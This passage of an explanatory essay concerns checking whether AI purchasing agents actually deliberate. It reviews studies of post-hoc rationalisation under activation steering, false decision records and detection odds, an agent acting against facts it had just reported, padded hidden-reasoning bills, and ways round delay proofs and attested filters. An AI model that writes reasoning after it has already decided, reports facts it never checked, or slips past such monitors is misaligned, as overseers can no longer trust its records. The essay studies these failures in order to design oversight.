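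In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) tested something close to this record check. One GPT-4.1 agent (the trader) proposed financial trades, and another (the risk manager) approved or rejected them. The trader could attach a short explanation and up to four claims in a fixed format, such as whether the trade was a hedge and whether its risk was within the limit. In a random share of cases, the risk manager checked some or all of the claims.

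Half the trades were within the limits but close to them. When the trader sent no claims, approvals of these trades fell sharply. With claims, approvals rose again, and bad approvals stayed rare even when the risk manager checked only a few claims at random. The rules partly caused the drop, because they required the risk manager to reject unclear trades that came without claims. The finding that small random checks work is more useful to an operator, since checking every line of every record would be slow.

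Bańka and Chudziak also work out when a false record stops paying. Suppose that it gains the writer $V$ if nobody notices and costs $L$ if somebody does, and that true and false records cost the same to write. With $p$ as the chance of detection, a false record doesn't pay if

$$(1 - p)\,V \le p\,L, \qquad \text{that is, when } p \ge \frac{V}{V + L}.$$

Suppose an operator saves $250 per contract by letting its agent fill in the record without looking anything up, but takes a net loss of $4,750 if an auditor finds out. The chance of detection has to be at least 5% to make this unprofitable on average. If an audit recognises only half of the empty records, the auditor has to examine at least one contract in ten.

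An operator that runs its own harness can delete the check whenever it becomes inconvenient. The check also covers only commitments made through the tool, so an agent could still promise the March order in a message.

### Decisions made before the thinking starts

A token count is weak evidence of deliberation, since 4,000 tokens of filler satisfy a 4,000-token minimum. Even sensible reasoning may come after the decision, as the refusal experiments by Ri and colleagues suggested.

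Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found much the same for an agent's choice to use a tool. They trained a simple classifier on the internal states of two small models, recorded just before the first reasoning token. Given one case where the model went on to use a tool and one where it didn't, the classifier could tell them apart more than 90% of the time.

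They then altered the model's internal state to push it towards or away from using a tool. At the strongest setting, this changed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test. The written reasoning often justified the new decision. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. The unaltered model said it couldn't play music. The altered model noted the same problem, reasoned that the user might want the tool anyway, and set the volume to 100.

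*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes two ways models justify a wrong answer after a similar push. They invent a false premise that supports it, or they state true premises and draw a conclusion that doesn't follow. An auditor could catch the second kind of error from the record alone, but would have to check the documents to catch the first.

An early leaning isn't always final. In Esakkiraja and colleagues' tests, the classifier read the same choice before the reasoning began and at its end over 80% of the time, so up to a fifth of decisions may have changed. An early decision can also be right. For a $40 lamp that the buyer can return, it probably doesn't matter when the agent decided.

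### Settling early and being right

An operator might hope to detect an agent that has settled too soon by looking inside the model. Mehta and Datta (2026) tried a version of this in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*. They had Llama-3.1-70B answer each of 100 research questions ten times by searching for documents. At the fourth step of each run, they recorded the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents what it has processed so far. They then measured how similar these states were across the ten runs of each question, and they call high similarity "representational commitment".

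When the states were more similar, the runs tended to vary less in length ($r = -0.35$). This accounts for about 12% of the differences between questions. The correlation was stronger for easy questions ($r = -0.57$) and absent for hard ones ($r = -0.02$), where an operator would most want a warning.

Similarity in retrieved text explains much of the link between hidden states and stable behaviour. Runs that had retrieved similar text behaved similarly, and the similarity of the text predicted stable behaviour better than the hidden states did ($r = -0.63$). Once Mehta and Datta controlled for it, the hidden states did not reliably improve the prediction.

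The measure also failed to separate right answers from wrong ones. On 62 questions the model was nearly always right, and on 21 it was nearly always wrong but usually gave the same answer. Average similarity was 0.903 in the first group and 0.932 in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. An agent that always buys the unsuitable chairs could therefore look as settled as one that always declines them. Mehta and Datta acknowledge that they never observed an agent ignoring evidence that should have changed its decision, so their measure can't show that any commitment was premature.

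Their other experiment tested whether the content of added text had an effect apart from its length. After the third step, they inserted either an instruction to commit to a strategy or neutral filler with the same number of tokens.

| | No insertion | Filler | Instruction to commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in run length | 0.112 | 0.132 | 0.095 |
| Correct answers | 92.3% | 90.2% | 90.8% |

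Runs with the instruction varied 28% less than runs with filler. Compared with no insertion, the reduction was 15% and no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The instruction did not improve accuracy. Filler did not reduce variation, which suggests that extra tokens alone are not enough. However, Mehta and Datta wrote the filler themselves, so the experiment did not test making a model think for longer. The instruction also asked the agent to commit, and Mehta and Datta advise against using it in general because it can reinforce a wrong interpretation.

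### When reasoning does change the action

In other experiments, written reasoning largely controlled what an agent did. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) used pairs of situations that differed only in whether a log file was locked. Two small models never moved the locked file when they used the reasoning they had written for that situation. When given the reasoning they had written for the unlocked version instead, one moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs and the other in 41 of 104, although their history showed that it was locked.

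*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that changing the reasoning text strongly affected which action an agent preferred, and that preferences usually settled around the middle of the reasoning.

As with the studies of refusals, difficulty may explain part of the disagreement. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) measures how far a model's internal answer runs ahead of what a reader could infer from its reasoning so far. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on questions that mostly need recall and 0.012 on graduate-level science questions. Reasoning therefore seems to contribute more to the answer when a model can't answer from memory. For a purchasing agent, the worry is a purchase that looks easy but isn't, such as well-priced chairs with a missing certificate.

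Ri and colleagues found that the signal that predicted a refusal was weak while the model read most of the request and rose sharply near the end. An operator could therefore have the agent fill in the record before anyone asks it whether to buy. A separate model call could look for the certificate, the quotes and the return terms without seeing the offer's deadline. This might keep an early leaning from shaping the search, though the experiments on refusals and tools didn't test it.

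### Tests for an empty record

The most informative test is to change a decisive fact and see whether the decision changes. For example, the operator can take the documents from a past purchase, replace a valid fire certificate with an expired one, and run the agent again. If the agent buys in both cases, it isn't using the certificate, even if its reasoning discusses fire safety at length.

An agent might pass this test without using its record, because it noticed the expiry date at once and wrote the record afterwards. To find out, the operator can alter the record instead. *Project Ariadne* (2026) sets out a general method, which is to replace one step of an agent's reasoning with a contradictory one, let the agent continue from there and compare the results. The two tests together separate four cases:

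| Changing the certificate changes the decision | Changing the record changes the decision | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The agent records the facts and acts on the record |
| Yes | No | The agent uses the facts but not the record |
| No | Yes | The agent acts on its record, but the record doesn't reflect the facts |
| No | No | Neither the certificate nor the record affects the decision |

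An operator might accept the second case, since the agent declines bad chairs even though its record is a formality. The third case is more dangerous than it looks because the reasoning in the record determines the decision, so a careless "certificate found" will lead to a purchase. The harness should therefore check the record against the documents. A model's behavior also varies from run to run, so the operator needs to test each version several times before drawing strong conclusions from a single change.

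A test that takes less work is to check whether the record includes considerations specific to this purchase. An operator could remove the names and prices from ten records and ask a second model to match each to the right set of documents. Guessing would get one of the ten right on average. If the second model does little better, the records are boilerplate. Passing this test shows only that the agent read the documents. In three cases from the experiments on belief and action, a model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then chose it anyway.

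The operator can also count how often deliberation ends in refusal. If 3% of offers are bad, the chance that 200 offers include no bad ones is about 0.2%, so an agent that has approved all 200 has almost certainly accepted at least one bad offer. Approving 50 out of 50 would be weak evidence of this, because there is a 22% chance that none of those offers was bad. An agent could meet a simple refusal quota by refusing at random, so the offers it refuses have to be the bad ones.

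The operator can test this directly by planting offers with known defects in a copy of the system where no order goes through, then counting how many the agent declines. Small samples can mislead here too, since an agent that catches all 30 planted defects could still be missing almost one in ten. The operator should also plant good offers to catch an agent that has become too cautious.

### What a customer can check about hidden reasoning

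All these tests need access to the agent, which a supplier or insurer usually lacks. Even the operator often sees only a summary of the reasoning it pays for, as *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) notes.

Customers can't learn much from the effort setting either. Moon compared Claude Sonnet 5 with effort set to "high" and with the setting left out, which Anthropic documents as equivalent, on 30 competition problems with five attempts at each. The explicit setting cost about 15% more per call ($0.080 against $0.070), and Moon detected no difference in accuracy. The experiment can't explain the higher cost. Moon treats the setting as one term of a contract that also includes the model, prompt, price schedule and date, so a promise of "high effort" means little unless it specifies those terms too.

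A token count also needs independent evidence. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that an audit can't establish how many tokens the model generated if it relies on evidence the provider controls. Even an accurate count may include padding. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) warns that a provider could add low-effort text to hidden reasoning, and a required minimum would give the provider an excuse to do so.

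Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, designed a protocol called TokenProv to make the count of reasoning tokens trustworthy. The user first signs a policy that says which models the agent may use and how much it may spend. The agent's harness then sends each request to a broker, which picks a provider and forwards the request to it. Both sides sign each handover. An auditor matches every request a provider accepted to exactly one charge, and checks that the reasoning tokens on the bill belong to that request. The provider supports its count with protected hardware or a cryptographic proof that it can produce later.

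With signed receipts, TokenProv ran at 94% to 107% of normal speed in tests on five models. Its token limits are maximums, but a marketplace could presumably add a minimum and reject an order placed after only 200 reasoning tokens. The auditor would then know that the model generated the required number of tokens, but not whether those tokens affected the purchase.

Proving every step of a model's computation is still far too slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that anyone can check such a proof in seconds or less, but producing one takes a lot of computation. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), one recent system needs 150 seconds per token for a model with 8 billion parameters. At that rate, proving 4,000 reasoning tokens for an offer that lasts 30 seconds would take almost seven days.

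### Proof that time passed

A verifiable delay function proves something simpler, that a computer carried out a long series of steps one after another. A common version starts with a number $x$ and squares it $T$ times within a special number system:

$$y = x^{2^T}.$$

Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so more computers don't make the work faster. The computer also produces a short proof that lets anyone check $y$ without repeating the work. Yesmukhanov and Tlessova (2026), in *Fresh-Challenge VDF Attestations for Model-Relative Response Latency*, timed a million steps at about 7 seconds on an Apple M4 computer, and the check at 12 milliseconds.

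If the fastest available machine runs $\rho$ steps a second, $T$ steps take at least $T/\rho$ seconds. On the M4, which ran about 142,000 steps a second, a 40-second delay needs about 5.7 million steps. A machine three times as fast would finish in about 13 seconds, so choosing $T$ to enforce a minimum delay requires a guess about how fast other people's hardware is.

The starting number also has to be new. If the hotel group's agent could choose it, the agent could do the squaring on Sunday and attach the proof to a contract on Monday. The supplier could prevent this by putting an unpredictable number in its offer. Even then, as Yesmukhanov and Tlessova explain, the proof doesn't identify who did the work, so the agent could pay someone else to do it.

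More importantly, the squaring is unrelated to the decision about the chairs. An agent could spend one second deciding to buy them and let another program do the squaring for the other 39. The proof can therefore support a waiting period but not a minimum amount of deliberation. If both sides trust a marketplace's clock, the marketplace can impose the same wait by holding the order, so a delay function is mainly useful when there is no clock they both trust.

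### Proof that a check ran

Attested execution provides information closer to what an outsider would want. Some processors can run a program in a protected area where even the machine's owner cannot alter it. The hardware signs a statement containing a fingerprint of the program, and anyone with the published code can check whether that code has the same fingerprint.

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used this to show that an agent's response had passed through a particular safety filter, while keeping the developer's own instructions private. Their checks detected every simulated attempt to change the filter, the signed statement or the response. This setup increased response times by 34% on average. The server cost about 18 times as much as an ordinary one, but still only 19 cents an hour.

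A hotel group could run its record check in such an area and send the signed statement with each order. The supplier would then know that the group had not secretly removed the check. The statement would also make a minimum believable enough to deter false urgency.

The statement doesn't show that the check is any good, because attestation identifies the code without establishing its quality (*The Proxy Knows Too Much*, 2026). One filter that Jin and colleagues used caught only 54% of unsafe text, and they warn against advertising their system as proof of safety. Their agent also called GPT-5.1 over the internet, so the model's thinking happened outside the protected area. *πCreds* (2026) adds that attackers with physical access to a machine can extract its signing key, which makes the machine's statements worthless.

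### Who would require a floor

Operators have the most direct reason to want a minimum, because bad contracts cost them money. But less thinking saves them money every day, so they will be tempted to weaken a minimum that they can change on their own. A large operator could put its finance or legal department in control of the check, instead of the team that pays for tokens.

Model providers may gain from requiring a minimum amount of thinking, whether or not it helps. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Who Pays for Thinking?*, model a provider that chooses how many candidate answers to generate for each request. When customers pay for each hidden token, the provider often earns more by generating more answers. When they pay a fixed price, extra computation brings in no revenue, so a provider that pays for the computation does as little as possible. In their measurements of three models, bills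 rose faster than costs in every configuration.

The same incentives would apply to a minimum. Suppose a minimum measured in tokens requires 2,500 extra reasoning tokens per contract, which cost a provider 2 cents to generate and sell for 5 cents. A provider that bills by the token would earn 3 cents more on each contract, so it would be happy to support the minimum. If it charged a fixed price instead, it would lose 2 cents on each contract and have a reason to meet the minimum with the cheapest text available.

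A marketplace can enforce a minimum more easily than a single operator because orders go through its own system and it can apply the same rule to every buyer. No buyer then loses to a rival that skipped the check, especially if the marketplace also uses an offer window. However, a marketplace that earns a commission on each sale loses that commission when a buyer deliberates and decides not to purchase. It is more likely to require a minimum if returns and disputes cost it more than the lost commissions.

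Insurers could require a record as a condition of cover and audit a sample after claims. But an insurer would tend to set the minimum too high. In the earlier example of a $50,000 contract, extra thinking stopped being worthwhile once the chance that the supplier leaves rose above about 20%. An insurer that pays for bad contracts but not for missed ones would still want the extra thinking. Letting the operator pay a higher premium to skip the minimum would reduce this problem.

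Only a regulator has a strong reason to protect people outside the deal, such as hotel guests at risk from unsuitable chairs. It could require operators to answer set questions before certain commitments, keep the records, and let an inspector rerun past cases with a decisive fact changed. These requirements would burden small businesses, which may have no way to replay an agent's decisions unless the company that supplied the agent provides one. The regulator should avoid prescribing a number of tokens, because models need fewer each year for the same work and a provider can add filler.
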